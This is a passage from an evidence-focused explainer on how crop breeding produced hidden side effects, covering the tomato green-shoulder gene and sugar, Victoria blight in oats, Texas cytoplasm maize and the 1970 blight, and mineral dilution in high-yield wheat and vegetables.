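Lupi and colleagues also overexpressed *SlGLK2*, making it unusually active, in tomatoes that had the *u* mutation and a defect in sensing light. In the one line they studied fully, the gene was about 28 times as active as in plants with the natural working version. The line's ripe fruit contained more soluble solids than fruit from either those plants or the unmodified parent. This evidence for sugar comes from a single line with an unusual genetic background, so it is little help in estimating the size of the loss in ordinary tomatoes.

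A better way to measure the loss is to repair the broken gene in place, so the plant still controls where and when it is active. Ezura and Park did this in 2026 with Micro-Tom, a miniature cultivar that carries *u*. Using the gene-editing enzyme Cas12a, they removed 13 letters near the extra one. This left the gene 12 letters shorter than the working version, and since 12 is a multiple of three, the cell could read the rest correctly. The repaired protein lacks about four amino acids from a part that varies widely between plant species.

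The green shoulders came back, and the gene was again most active near the stem. In a related line, the enzyme had removed only four DNA letters. That line's gene still had an early stop signal and its fruit stayed light green, so the editing process alone does not explain the return of the green shoulders.

| Ripe fruit | Unedited Micro-Tom | Repaired gene | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soluble solids (°Brix) | 6.3 | 7.4 | 17% higher |
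| Tocopherol (micrograms per gram) | 37.25 | 62.05 | 67% higher |
| Lycopene and beta-carotene | – | – | not significant |
| Fruit weight and size | – | – | about the same |

Degrees Brix measure soluble solids by how much the juice bends light, and one degree corresponds to roughly one gram per 100 grams of juice. Tocopherols are the compounds that act as vitamin E. Powell and colleagues had concluded from overexpression that *u* lowers lycopene. The repair does not support that part of their conclusion, although a moderate difference could have gone undetected with only five samples per line.

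The other samples were small too, with four per line for soluble solids and three for tocopherol. Ezura and Park grew the plants in a chamber at a constant 24°C and thinned each plant to fewer than ten fruits. They treated both lines alike, so thinning alone cannot explain the difference in sugar, but the difference might be larger or smaller on a plant with a full crop. Small tomatoes also have more surface for their volume than large ones, so Mattia and Scott would expect any effect of greener shoulders to show up more readily in small fruit. Ezura and Park did not compare the repaired protein directly with the original working one. The 17 per cent difference was measured in one miniature cultivar and, for these reasons, may not apply to a supermarket tomato.

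The evidence on vitamin E is more consistent. Lupi and colleagues compared Micro-Tom plants carrying natural versions of the gene, without overexpression. Ripe fruit had more total tocopherol (vitamin E) when the gene worked, but green fruit showed no such difference. The researchers attribute this to chlorophyll, which breaks down during ripening and releases phytol, a compound the fruit can recycle into tocopherol. A greener unripe tomato therefore has more raw material for vitamin E when it turns red.

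The nutritional loss is harder to judge. Alpha-tocopherol has the most vitamin E activity in people, but only the gamma and delta forms fell significantly in Lupi and colleagues' *u* fruit. In Ezura and Park's repaired fruit, however, both alpha- and gamma-tocopherol rose. Lupi and colleagues took their tocopherol samples from near the stem, where *SlGLK2* is most active, so the difference across a whole tomato may be smaller than they measured.

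### A field test that found no loss of sugar

Mattia and Scott also measured soluble solids in their Florida trial, and they reject the claim that selecting *u* made tomatoes less sweet. They crossed tomatoes with different unripe colours, let the hybrids self-pollinate, and grew the resulting families in the field. Plants in the same family could inherit different versions of the colour gene, along with a random mix of their grandparents' other genes. If the working version raised sugar substantially, green-shouldered plants should have been sweeter on average.

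Green-shouldered and uniform light green plants had nearly the same average soluble solids: 4.87 and 4.92 per cent in spring, and 3.80 and 3.75 per cent in autumn. In one family, the green-shouldered plants were higher in spring, at 5.56 per cent against 5.09, but slightly lower in autumn, at 4.11 against 4.21. The darkness of the unripe fruit was almost unrelated to soluble solids in either season. Mattia and Scott also grew Ailsa Craig and Craigella, the pair in which Powell and colleagues had found a 10 per cent difference. Ailsa Craig was again higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

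| Comparison | Growing conditions | Soluble solids with a working gene |
|---|---|---|
| Added *Arabidopsis* gene (Powell and colleagues) | Pots in a greenhouse | 21% higher |
| Ailsa Craig and Craigella (Powell and colleagues) | Pots in a greenhouse | 10% higher |
| Ailsa Craig and Craigella (Mattia and Scott) | Field | No significant difference |
| Crossed families, spring (Mattia and Scott) | Field | 1% lower |
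| Crossed families, autumn (Mattia and Scott) | Field | 1% higher |
| Repaired gene in Micro-Tom (Ezura and Park) | Growth chamber | 17% higher |

All the clear gains came from plants grown indoors. According to Mattia and Scott, a greenhouse study, Nguyen, Vrebalov and colleagues' *Tomato GOLDEN2-LIKE transcription factors reveal molecular gradients* (2014), also found 20 to 40 per cent more soluble solids in tomatoes with the working gene. Mattia and Scott suggest several reasons why indoor and field results differ. Leaves in the field shade many fruits, and green shoulders develop only in the light. Plants in pots may also suffer from cramped roots or uneven watering, and a fruit's own photosynthesis could matter more when the plant is under stress. Scott had seen fruit shoulders turn dark green on plants dying of bacterial wilt, as if the fruit were compensating for the lost leaves. Mattia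 and Scott present the role of stress as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

The field trial also has weaknesses. The plants differed in leaf cover, shape and flowering time, which can all affect sugar and could easily hide a small gain within one family. The averages also combine different mixtures of families. Still, a general gain of 10 per cent would have raised the spring average by about half a percentage point, and the data show no sign of that.

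Ezura and Park later changed only this gene and soluble solids rose, so it is hard to argue that the gene has no effect on sugar. It is still unclear how much of the effect survives in full-sized plants grown in a field. The most direct way to find out would be to grow repaired commercial cultivars next to unrepaired ones on a farm.

Mattia and Scott's trial also suggests that growers might not need pale fruit to avoid yellow shoulder. One parent line had uniformly dark "apple green" fruit, and none of it had the disorder. The line's dark-fruited descendants had about as little yellow shoulder as light green plants, and in autumn they tended to have more soluble solids than most other groups. But their leaves were also darker, so the extra sugar may have come from the leaves.

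### How much of the lost flavour the gene explains

Harry Klee, who studies the chemistry of fruit flavour at the University of Florida and was not involved in Powell's research, told the Los Angeles Times when her paper came out that the mutation was "not the entire reason the modern tomato stinks", but "a real significant part of it". Powell agreed that the gene was only one cause. Klee added that people can taste a 10 per cent difference in sugar, but he was speaking before the Florida trial. If the loss of sugar in the field is well below 10 per cent, the gene contributed less to the decline in flavour than he thought.

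Klee later joined a much broader study. Tieman, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *A chemical genetic roadmap to improved tomato flavor*, measured flavour chemicals in 398 modern, heirloom and wild tomatoes and sequenced their genomes. They also gave some of the tomatoes to consumer panels, in which about 75 people rated more than 100 varieties for qualities including sweetness, sourness and overall liking (Tieman, 2017, *Bringing the flavor back to modern tomatoes*). By comparing the ratings with the chemistry, the researchers identified which compounds mattered most to the tasters. Modern commercial varieties had significantly less of many of these compounds than older varieties.

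These losses went beyond sugar. Wang and Seymour's commentary on the research, *Tomato Flavour*, lists lower levels of sugars, organic acids and several volatile compounds, the airborne molecules that give a tomato its aroma, including the floral-smelling phenylacetaldehyde. Tomatoes contain over 400 aroma compounds, at least 20 of which contribute to flavour. Plants make them by many chemical routes, so a defect in the fruit's chloroplasts could hardly account for all the aroma losses. Some of these compounds also make a tomato taste sweeter without adding sugar, so a modern tomato may taste even less sweet than its sugar content suggests.

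Even a small amount of a volatile can strongly affect flavor. In figures from Klee's laboratory that Wang and Seymour reproduce, a tomato contains about 3,100 parts per billion of hexanal, which smells of cut grass, and one part per billion of beta-damascenone, which smells fruity. The two are about equally strong relative to the lowest concentrations that people can smell. A breeder who measured only sugar and acid would miss changes in both. Tasting panels can detect these changes, but Tieman considers the panels too slow and expensive for routine breeding.

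The genome comparison showed that modern tomatoes had lost many of the alleles for high levels of desirable volatiles. According to Wang and Seymour, the alleles for volatiles made from carotenoids were an exception, because carotenoids colour the fruit and breeders had selected for colour. Choosing tomatoes by eye therefore seems to have preserved part of their aroma, though it also spread a mutation that can reduce their sugar.

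The decline in sugar has more than one cause. Larger tomatoes tend to contain less sugar, and breeders selected for large fruit. They also bred hybrids with a mutation called *ripening inhibitor*, which keeps the fruit firm during shipping but often leaves it with poor flavour and incomplete colour.

Handling after harvest can also reduce aroma, regardless of how the tomato was bred. Cold storage lowers the activity of thousands of genes, including some needed to make volatiles, and some of these genes do not recover when the tomato returns to room temperature. Even an heirloom tomato with a working copy of *SlGLK2* could lose aroma in a refrigerator.

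## Useful genes that exposed crops to new diseases

Breeders could have tested for the side effects of the tomato colour mutation at any time, but two other useful genes, one in oats and one in maize, each did little visible harm until a particular fungus reached the fields. Each gene made the plant's cells sensitive to a toxin from that fungus. By the time the fungus arrived, farmers were growing plants with that gene on millions of acres.

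### Rust resistance and blight in oats

Crown rust is a fungal disease of oat leaves. In *Breeding oat for resistance to the crown rust pathogen Puccinia coronata*, Park, Boshoff and colleagues (2022) report that it can halve the yield of a susceptible cultivar, and put average US losses at more than 13.7 million bushels a year from 1918 to 1930. Breeders found strong resistance in Victoria, a South American oat, and crossed it into American cultivars. Victoria's resistance gene, *Pc-2*, spread through US oats in the 1940s.

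Oats with the Victoria resistance then began to die of a new disease, which plant pathologists named Victoria blight. According to *Death Be Not Proud*, a review of cell death in plant diseases, the blight "decimated" US oat production. The fungus that causes it, *Cochliobolus victoriae*, makes a toxin called victorin. *Exploring fungal RiPPs from the perspective of chemical ecology* explains that the fungus cannot cause the disease without this toxin, and that the toxin selectively harms oats with a gene called *Vb*. Oats that had inherited *Pc-2* from Victoria turned out to have *Vb* as well.

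If this had been linkage drag, breeders could have solved it by finding a plant in which the two genes had separated. Geneticists looked for one in crosses. They also exposed oats to victorin and kept the survivors, but these had generally lost the Victoria rust resistance too.

Failing to separate two genes does not prove that they are one gene. If they separate in one reproductive cell in 1,000, a breeder who checks 3,000 cells has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one separation (1 - 0.999^3000). If they lie ten times closer together, the chance is only 26 per cent. Results from Victoria are also hard to interpret. Park and colleagues list two more rust-resistance genes in it, *Pc11* and *Pc12*, and no reference line that carries *Pc-2* alone. A descendant that resists both diseases might therefore get its rust resistance from *Pc11* or *Pc12*.

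Still, the likeliest explanation is that *Pc-2* and *Vb* are the same gene, and research on plant immunity has shown how that could work.

### How the toxin turns a defence against the plant

Plants detect many invaders with a family of proteins inside their cells, called NB-LRR proteins after two parts of their structure. *Arabidopsis* has about 150 of them, according to Nishimura and Dangl's *Arabidopsis and the Plant Immune System*. When one of these proteins detects an invader, the cell mounts a strong defence and often kills itself.

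*The necrotrophic effector protein SnTox3 re-programs metabolism* explains that whether cell death helps the plant depends on how the invader feeds. Rusts are biotrophs, which need living cells, so they starve when the cells around them die. *C. victoriae* is a necrotroph, which kills plant tissue and feeds on it, so the same response helps it.

Some *Arabidopsis* plants are sensitive to victorin, so Lorang and colleagues could look for the cause in a plant much easier to study than oats. They traced the susceptibility to a single gene, *LOV1*, which encodes an NB-LRR protein. *Identification of candidate genes responsible for the susceptibility of apple* summarises the mechanism. The LOV1 protein guards a second protein, TRX-h5. When victorin attacks TRX-h5, it activates LOV1 and the cell dies. Susceptibility is dominant, so one copy of *LOV1* is enough. A plant without the LOV1 protein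 stays healthy because nothing triggers cell death.

These experiments show that a type of protein that normally protects plants can make a plant ill. They do not identify *Vb*, which is an oat gene. *A chromosome-level, fully phased genome assembly of the oat crown rust fungus* reports that, as of 2022, nobody had isolated a crown-rust resistance gene from oats or their wild relatives.

Oats are probably not an isolated case. Susceptibility to Alternaria blotch in apples is also dominant, and the researchers who studied it suspect a similar mechanism. *Effectors of Plant Necrotrophic Fungi* describes a wheat gene, *Tsn1*, that makes plants more vulnerable to fungi that produce a toxin called ToxA.

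### Why seed companies wanted Texas cytoplasm

A maize plant makes pollen in its tassel and seed in its ears. To produce hybrid seed, a company grows two inbred lines side by side and has to stop one from pollinating itself. Workers used to pull off that line's tassels by hand. Plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm (cms-T) produce no working pollen, so using them saved companies this labour. UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025) reports that by the 1960s, most maize in the Corn Belt came from cms-T inbreds.

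Cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, contains the mitochondria, which release energy and have a little DNA of their own. A maize plant inherits its mitochondria from its mother, so every seed from a cms-T plant receives the gene for sterility. But farmers need pollen to get a crop. Schnable Lab's *Cytoplasmic Male Sterility* explains that two genes in the nucleus can restore fertility, and a company could supply these through the father. The resulting hybrid made pollen but still had its mother's mitochondria.

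The mitochondrial gene *T-urf13* arose by accident. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* describes how it formed when parts of two other mitochondrial genes joined, with about 88 per cent of its sequence coming from a region that normally codes for no protein. The gene codes for URF13, a small protein in the inner membrane of the mitochondria.

Wise, Bronson and colleagues (1999), in *The Genetics, Pathology, and Molecular Biology of T-Cytoplasm Male Sterility in Maize*, report that cms-T plants are male-sterile because the layer of cells that feeds the developing pollen breaks down too early. These cells are rich in mitochondria, which may be why URF13 harms them but not the rest of the plant, though the exact mechanism remains uncertain.

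Researchers understand the sensitivity to disease better. Southern corn leaf blight comes from *Cochliobolus heterostrophus*, a relative of the oat fungus. Race O, the strain American growers already knew, was seldom a serious problem. Race T, unlike Race O, makes a poison called T-toxin. When T-toxin binds to URF13, the protein forms pores in the mitochondrial membrane, the membrane loses its electrical charge and the cell dies, according to *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility*. Maize with normal cytoplasm has no URF13. In *Interactions of Corn Tissues with Helminthosporium Blight Fungi*, Comstock found that cms-T seedlings were at least 80 times more sensitive to the toxin than normal ones.

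The evidence that one gene causes both effects is stronger here than in oats. Some plants that researchers grew from cultured cms-T tissue were both fertile and resistant to the toxin. *URF13-T codes for a 13kd polypeptide* reports that all but one of these plants had lost the gene *T-urf13*, and the exception had a copy with a premature stop signal. Losing or disabling this one gene removed both the sterility and the sensitivity, so a seed company could not keep the sterility and breed out the sensitivity.

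### Trials that could not reveal the flaw

Breeders checked male-sterile maize for side effects. At Cornell University, Everett and Loesch compared sterile and fertile plants of one inbred line and two hybrids, measuring more than 500 plants per entry. Height and yield did not differ significantly. A very preliminary test suggested that the sterile plants were more susceptible to the diseases smut and stalk rot. A follow-up, *Reaction of cytoplasmic male sterile plants to Gibberella zeae and Ustilago zeae*, found no significant difference in stalk rot and less smut in the tassels of sterile plants. Everett and Loesch do not specify which sterile cytoplasm they used, so their results may not apply to cms-T.

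Larger trials of the same kind would not have helped, because a field trial exposes plants only to the fungi present that season, and race O does not make T-toxin. Repeating yield trials over several years can average out good and bad weather, but it cannot show how plants will respond to a fungus that has not arrived.

An early warning came from the Philippines. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that researchers discovered the dangerous race there in 1961 and that it first appeared in the Corn Belt in 1969. A student thesis at the agricultural college in Los Baños, *The reaction to Helminthosporium leaf spot and pollen fertility of crosses*, describes tests of crosses between nine local inbreds and a line with sterile cytoplasm in the 1962 wet season. Villareal's 1963 master's thesis, *The effect of "T" cytoplasm on susceptibility to helminthosporium leaf spot*, examined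 the suspected link between the cytoplasm and the disease.

Later accounts differ on whether anyone had seen race T before the epidemic. *T-Toxin Virulence Genes* describes it as "never-before-seen" in 1970. Scientists may have seen the damage in the Philippines without recognising that a separate race caused it. Either way, an American company that repeated the Philippine tests at home in the early 1960s would probably have found nothing, but it could have learned more by sending its own inbreds to Los Baños.

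The United States also had a warning, from a different fungus. In the autumn of 1967, the plant pathologist Gayle Worf collected maize with unfamiliar symptoms near Hancock, Wisconsin. The disease, which Worf's group called yellow leaf blight, spread to many farms after a cool, wet spring the following year. In seed producers' fields, the cms-T female parents were badly blighted, while the male parents beside them were almost healthy. Worf and a colleague, Deane Arny, then planted pairs of inbreds that differed only in their cytoplasm, and found that the cms-T plants were susceptible and the others resistant.

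Worf presented these findings to seed producers in the autumn of 1968 and suggested they return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites. The main distributor of inbred seed to the trade objected angrily. Worf wrote this account in 2020, but the team had published its comparison of inbreds in 1970.

Chemists later confirmed that the two diseases exploited the same flaw. According to JGI, a US genome research institute, scientists identified the yellow leaf blight toxin in 1973 and found that it, too, harms only cms-T maize and targets URF13. Worf and Arny had therefore already demonstrated the weakness in the field, but nobody could have inferred from their plots that a far more destructive fungus would exploit it two years later.

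### The epidemic of 1970

The blight took hold in Florida in the spring of 1970 and moved north during the summer. Some southern states lost half their harvest. Bruns puts the national loss at 15 per cent of the crop, worth $1.0 billion at the time. Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, estimate about 16 per cent, or $8 billion in current money. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* gives a much higher figure of 25 per cent.

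The share of maize with Texas cytoplasm is less certain. Sidik, in *next pandemic could strike crops not people*, gives "up to 90 percent", while Balint-Kurti and Pataky write only that it produced most of the hybrid seed planted that year. According to North Dakota State University's teaching page *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*, nearly all the cytoplasm used for male sterility was the Texas type. This is not the share of all maize, because companies could still make hybrids by removing tassels. "Most" is well supported, and 90 per cent is best read as an upper estimate.

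The 1970 epidemic caused an unusually large loss for a single disease, though some people doubt that it was as exceptional as its reputation suggests. *Blight is right* (2012), a blog post, gives 12 per cent as the normal loss from all maize diseases combined, compared with 15 per cent from this one disease. The post also quotes a commenter who once showed a seminar audience about 70 years of changes in US maize yields without the dates and asked them to find 1970, which nobody could do. The blogger tried it and agreed that the year did not stand out much, but still blamed genetic uniformity for the blight. National yields vary a lot for other reasons, such as drought, so the exercise is a poor test of what caused the losses in 1970. Comparisons between plants with different cytoplasm are much better evidence.

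The epidemic lasted one year, as companies went back to normal cytoplasm and to removing tassels by hand. Texas cytoplasm stayed in use longer in South Africa, where breeders withdrew it only after an outbreak in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management*, a review of maize diseases in Africa.

### What uniformity adds

A hidden flaw and uniform planting are separate problems. Suppose a country grows one genotype, and each year there is a 1 in 20 chance that a new disease destroys it. The average loss is 5 per cent a year, but the country loses its whole crop about once every 20 years. Suppose instead that it grows ten genotypes on equal areas, each with its own flaw and an independent 1 in 20 chance of failing each year. The average loss is still 5 per cent, but the country would lose half its crop or more only about once in 16,000 years.

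This calculation assumes that the ten genotypes fail independently. If they share a flaw, they can fail together, as can AI models that share an error. American farmers planted more than one variety of maize in 1970. That spring, according to AgWeb, the Illinois plant pathologist Art Hooker wrote that the many inbred lines gave hybrids some genetic variability, but he warned about their uniform cytoplasm. The differences in their nuclear genes offered little protection. Comstock compared 17 cms-T lines and detected no difference in their tolerance of the toxin.

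Counting cultivars can therefore overstate how diverse a crop is. *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* cites a National Academy of Sciences committee that found that six cultivars covered 68 per cent of the US cotton area in 1970. Such counts are useful, but one for maize would not have revealed that most of its hybrids shared one mitochondrial gene.

The calculation also assumes a fixed chance of failure, but planting one genotype widely can raise it. A fungus that can attack a common plant has more to feed on and spreads more easily. Crown rust on Prairie oats is an example. According to Top Crop Manager, a Canadian farming magazine, surveys in 2010 found no crown rust able to overcome the resistance gene *Pc91*. By 2019, after farmers had planted cultivars with the gene over large areas, more than 70 per cent of samples from the eastern Prairies could overcome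 it. The oats lost the gene's protection, but no one has reported that *Pc91* had a harmful second effect, whereas *Pc-2* left oats open to a disease that other oats resisted.

Something similar may have happened with Texas cytoplasm (cms-T), since two fungi that exploited it appeared at about the same time. Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, found the genes for T-toxin in ancestral species, which suggests they are much older than cms-T maize. The spread of cms-T may have given the fungi a new use for this rare, old toxin.

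Other crops had hidden flaws but did not fail all at once. In the Philippines, the weakness of T cytoplasm showed up in experimental crosses, where it could do little damage. Oats with the Victoria resistance were also used in Australia, where the blight fungus was present, but *Inheritance of Rust Resistance in Crosses Involving Oat Variety Garry* (1960) reports that the disease had never become serious there. The high-protein maize that lost starch in Illinois was only a small experimental strain. The tomato mutation became nearly universal, but its effect on sugar does not need an outside event to trigger it, so it could lower quality across the market without causing a sudden collapse.

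Balint-Kurti and Pataky defend the maize industry on the grounds that race T was hard to foresee. They argue that the epidemic was an unlucky result of a real technical advance, not the grievous error that textbooks often describe. Their argument is persuasive about the flaw itself, which American trials could hardly have detected before the late 1960s, but less so about how widely companies used Texas cytoplasm. Companies could have kept more of their seed on normal cytoplasm without knowing what was wrong with the Texas type, although they would have had to pay people to remove the tassels.

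## Higher yields and lower concentrations of minerals and protein

Seed companies could get rid of Texas cytoplasm by going back to the normal type. Low mineral concentrations are harder to fix because they can result from high yield. Breeders of wheat, rice and maize wanted more grain per hectare, and most of what they added was starch. A plant that makes more starch doesn't necessarily take up more zinc, so the concentration of zinc in its grain can fall.

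Suppose a field yields 3 tonnes of wheat per hectare, with 35 milligrams of zinc in each kilogram. The harvest contains 105 grams of zinc. A new cultivar doubles the yield to 6 tonnes, and the zinc in the grain rises by 60 per cent, to 168 grams. Each kilogram now has 28 milligrams, 20 per cent less than before:

new concentration ÷ old concentration = (1 + 0.60) ÷ (1 + 1.00) = 0.80

This example illustrates the dilution effect. The field produces more zinc than it used to and can supply more people. But someone who eats 300 grams of this wheat a day gets 8.4 milligrams of zinc instead of 10.5, and would have to eat 375 grams a day to get 10.5 milligrams.

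### Dilution by fertiliser and by breeding

Agronomists have known since the 1940s that fertiliser and irrigation can dilute the minerals in a crop. *Declining Fruit and Vegetable Nutrient Composition* (Davis, 2009) describes raspberry plants that received extra phosphorus. At the highest dose, they grew to 2.2 times the dry weight of unfertilised plants. Their phosphorus concentration was about 20 per cent higher, but the concentrations of all eight other minerals were lower, mostly by 20 to 55 per cent. With that much growth, the concentration of a mineral falls by about 55 per cent if the plant takes up no more of it. So the plants had taken up hardly any more of the worst-affected minerals, and about three-quarters more of a mineral whose concentration fell by 20 per cent.

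Fertiliser does not always have this effect. *Mineral nutrient composition of vegetables, fruits and grains* (Marles, 2017) summarises field experiments from 1985 in which Steve McGrath tested winter wheat for dilution and found none. Mineral concentrations generally rose with yield, except for manganese, which stayed the same.

Davis calls the other kind, in which the extra yield comes from breeding, "genetic dilution". He finds it unsurprising, because carbohydrate usually makes up 80 to 90 per cent of the dry weight of fruits, vegetables and grains. A breeder who selects for yield is selecting mostly for carbohydrate, and the other nutrients may or may not increase in proportion. Both kinds of dilution can occur on the same farm, since the high-yielding cultivars of the 1960s also responded better to fertiliser. Researchers have to grow different cultivars in the same soil and season to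 separate the two effects.

### What food tables can and cannot show

The best-known figures come from much weaker evidence. Davis, Epp and Riordan (2004), in *Changes in USDA Food Composition Data for 43 Garden Crops*, compared 13 nutrients in 39 vegetables, three melons and strawberries, using the food composition tables that the US Department of Agriculture published in 1950 and 1999. They first adjusted for moisture, because fresh vegetables are mostly water and a small difference in water content makes a large difference in dry matter. Mustard greens, for example, were 92.2 per cent water in the older table and 90.8 per cent in the newer one, which means 18 per cent more dry matter.

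*Trade-Offs in Agriculture and Nutrition*, a short article by Davis for the Institute of Food Technologists, gives median declines across crops of 6 per cent for protein, 9 for phosphorus, 15 for iron, 16 for calcium, about 20 for vitamin C and 38 for riboflavin. The other seven nutrients, including vitamin A and thiamin, showed no reliable change.

The figures for single crops are much less certain. The 1950 table gives no margins of error, so Davis and his co-authors had to assume them. If the old margins were as wide as those of 1999, 42 per cent of the 256 comparisons they could test showed no clear change, and if they were twice as wide, 64 per cent showed none. More than a quarter of the clear changes were increases. For example, vitamin A in carrots had more than doubled. Breeders had been selecting carrots for a darker orange, which is a visible sign of carotenoids, the source of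 the vitamin.

Tables have other weaknesses that statistical tests cannot correct. Some early laboratories reported too much iron because they had not washed all the soil off the food, and soil contains far more iron than any vegetable. Samples of the same vegetable also vary widely (the standard deviation is 30 to 40 per cent of the mean for calcium and 53 per cent for iron), and many entries are based on very few samples. The 1999 figure for calcium in kale comes from a single sample. The figure for dandelion greens comes from no new samples and is identical to the one from 1950, so comparing tables can miss real changes as well as show false ones.

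Davis and colleagues think changes in cultivars are the most likely explanation for any real declines, but they could not test this because their tables do not record which cultivars the laboratories analysed. They point out that farmers routinely add nitrogen and phosphorus, yet phosphorus fell, and so did protein, which plants build from nitrogen. This counts against exhausted soil, which popular accounts often blame. Carbon dioxide is a better candidate than soil. In experiments that doubled it, or applied certain other stresses, wheat and rice mostly lost minerals, including 17 per cent of their iron and 28 per cent of their zinc. But the actual rise between 1950 and 1999 was far smaller than a doubling, and neither soil nor air easily explains why so many nutrients increased.

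Other countries' tables give similar results. *Historical changes in the mineral content of fruit and vegetables* (Mayer, Trenchard and Rayns, 2022) reports that iron in British produce fell by 50 per cent between 1940 and 2019, copper by 49 per cent and magnesium by 10 per cent. In Australia, *Monitoring the Mineral Content of Plant Foods in Food Composition Databases* (Jenkins, Murthy and Rangan, 2024) matched 130 foods across three decades of tables. Only 62 had any updated mineral values. Iron in fruit had fallen by 48 per cent.

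Davis reanalysed the American and British studies in 2009 and found that 25 of 33 medians had fallen, 11 of them significantly, while none had risen significantly. He finds it "scarcely credible" that separate errors would all push in the same direction. But the errors could share a cause. If laboratories everywhere adopted cleaner and more specific methods, measured values for several minerals would fall together even if the food had not changed. The tables therefore give reason to look for a decline but are a poor guide to its size. Some press reports have claimed far more than the tables show. The Quadram Institute, a British food research centre, had to correct a claim that tomatoes had lost 90 per cent of their nutrients.

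### Victorian wheat and modern wheat from one field

Researchers at Rothamsted, an agricultural station north of London, have grown wheat on a field called Broadbalk since 1843. They dry a sample of every harvest and store it in a sealed container. For *Evidence of decreasing mineral density in wheat grain* (2008), Fan, Zhao and colleagues could therefore analyse grain from 1845 and 2005 in the same laboratory with the same methods, which removes the main objection to food tables. They tested 362 samples from eight plots with different fertiliser treatments. The station had grown 16 cultivars over the years, each among the most common in England at the time.

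Concentrations of zinc, iron, copper and magnesium in the grain stayed roughly level until the mid-1960s. In 1968 the station changed to short-strawed wheats, the semi-dwarf cultivars of the Green Revolution, and all four concentrations fell. By 2000–2005 the grain had 33 to 49 per cent less zinc, 25 to 39 per cent less copper, 23 to 27 per cent less iron and 20 to 27 per cent less magnesium, depending on the plot, than the average for the old long-strawed wheats.

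The station had also stored soil, and none of these minerals had become scarcer in it. Total zinc had risen by 40 to 60 per cent since 1860. The portion that plants can readily absorb had also increased in the one plot where the team measured it. Mineral concentrations also fell in grain from the plot that received farmyard manure, which is evidence against the idea that organic methods would reverse the trend.

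Simple dilution does not explain the whole decline. On the plot that has never received fertiliser, the yield has stayed at about one tonne per hectare for 160 years, yet its grain also lost minerals after 1968. The harvest index, the share of the plant's above-ground mass that ends up as grain, did change there. *Modern wheat classes converge in grain mineral nutrition* (Sever, 2025) reports that grain made up about 30 per cent of the old tall wheats and makes up about 50 per cent of modern ones. A tonne of grain used to come from about 3.3 tonnes of plant and now comes from about two. The stems and leaves hold minerals that the plant later moves into the grain, so a smaller plant may have less to move. Fan and colleagues similarly suggest that short wheats send much more sugar to the grain without a proportionate increase in minerals. In their statistical analysis, both yield and harvest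 index helped to explain the falls in zinc, copper and magnesium, but only harvest index helped to explain the fall in iron.

Carbon dioxide levels and the weather also changed over the period, so the archive alone cannot rule them out as causes. But from 1988 to 1990 the station grew an old cultivar, Squarehead's Master, beside a modern one, Brimstone. Brimstone had 18 to 29 per cent less of the four minerals. Across the whole archive, the short-strawed wheats averaged 19 to 28 per cent less than the long-strawed ones. The environment can therefore explain little of the gap, because two cultivars grown in the same air, soil and rain differed by about as much as wheats grown a century apart.

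Selenium is an exception. Marles describes a companion study of the same archive, in which dilution had only a small effect on selenium concentrations. They depended mainly on sulphur from fertiliser and polluted air, because sulphur hinders the plant's uptake of selenium.

Broadbalk is only one field, and its founders laid it out before modern statistics and did not replicate the plots. Fan and colleagues therefore had to treat different years as replicates. They also analysed whole grain, whereas most people eat white flour.

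### Old and new cultivars side by side

The most direct test is to grow old and new cultivars side by side. In 2009, Davis knew of four such comparisons that measured nutrients. One compared broccoli hybrids of similar age, and the other three covered several decades of breeding.

| Crop | Cultivars | Where grown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 27 hybrids, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s | South Carolina | Heavier heads had lower concentrations of calcium and magnesium |
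| Winter wheat | 14, from 1873 to 1995 | Kansas, two sites | Six minerals fell by 0.20 to 0.33% a year |
| Bread wheat | About 16, from 1950 to 1992 | Mexico | Iron, zinc and phosphorus fell by about 0.3% a year |
| Maize | 45, from 1920 to 2001 | Iowa and California | Protein, oil and three amino acids fell by 8 to 13% over 80 years; starch rose 2% |

In the broccoli trial, the correlations between head weight and mineral concentration ranged from -0.46 to -0.69. The heads were all about the same size, so the heavier ones were denser. A dense head contained nearly the same amount of calcium as a light one, spread through more broccoli. The researchers attribute this to the plant's two transport systems. Sugars reach the head through the phloem, while calcium and magnesium arrive mainly with water through the xylem, so the plant can send more sugar to the head without sending more of these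 minerals.

The broccoli hybrids in this trial averaged 3.4 milligrams of calcium per gram of dry matter, about a quarter of the official American figure of 12.9 in 1950. Even the hybrid with the most calcium had only about a third of the 1950 figure. Calcium varied far more with the growing season than with the hybrid's genes. Without a 1940s broccoli grown in the same field, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from changes in the plant and how much from the way the old laboratory measured calcium.

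The maize result resembles that of the long Illinois experiment, in which starch and protein moved in opposite directions, except that no one was selecting the maize for protein. Yields slightly more than doubled while protein concentration fell by roughly a tenth, so an acre of modern maize produces about 80 per cent more protein than an acre did in the 1920s.

For Kansas wheat, all 12 correlations between yield and minerals were negative, but only five were statistically significant. According to Marles, zinc declined with release date at both sites, iron and selenium at one site each, and copper at neither. *An Unintended Consequence of Increasing Crop Yields* (2012), a conference summary, puts the genetic losses in wheat, maize and broccoli at 1.6 to 3.7 per cent per decade. This is slower than the decline at Broadbalk in England, where minerals fell by a quarter or more within 40 years,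 so the Broadbalk figures should not be taken as typical of wheat.

Two more trials that Marles describes had less uniform results. Murphy and colleagues (2008) grew 56 wheats released between 1842 and 1965 in the north-western United States alongside seven modern ones. The modern wheats had less of seven minerals, and calcium was also lower, though not significantly. Most of the decline, however, was in soft white wheat, which is used for pastry and noodles. In hard red wheat, which is used for bread, only zinc had fallen, and magnesium had risen slightly.

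Murphy and colleagues suggest that millers caused part of this. Flour with a high ash content (ash is the mineral residue left after burning) makes darker products, such as grey noodles, so breeders of soft wheat select for low ash. If that is right, the breeders were deliberately removing minerals and measuring the result, but considered only how minerals affect color. The second trial, by Ficco and colleagues (2009), compared old and modern Italian pasta (durum) wheats. The trial found dilution for magnesium and zinc, none for iron, and no clear historical decline overall.

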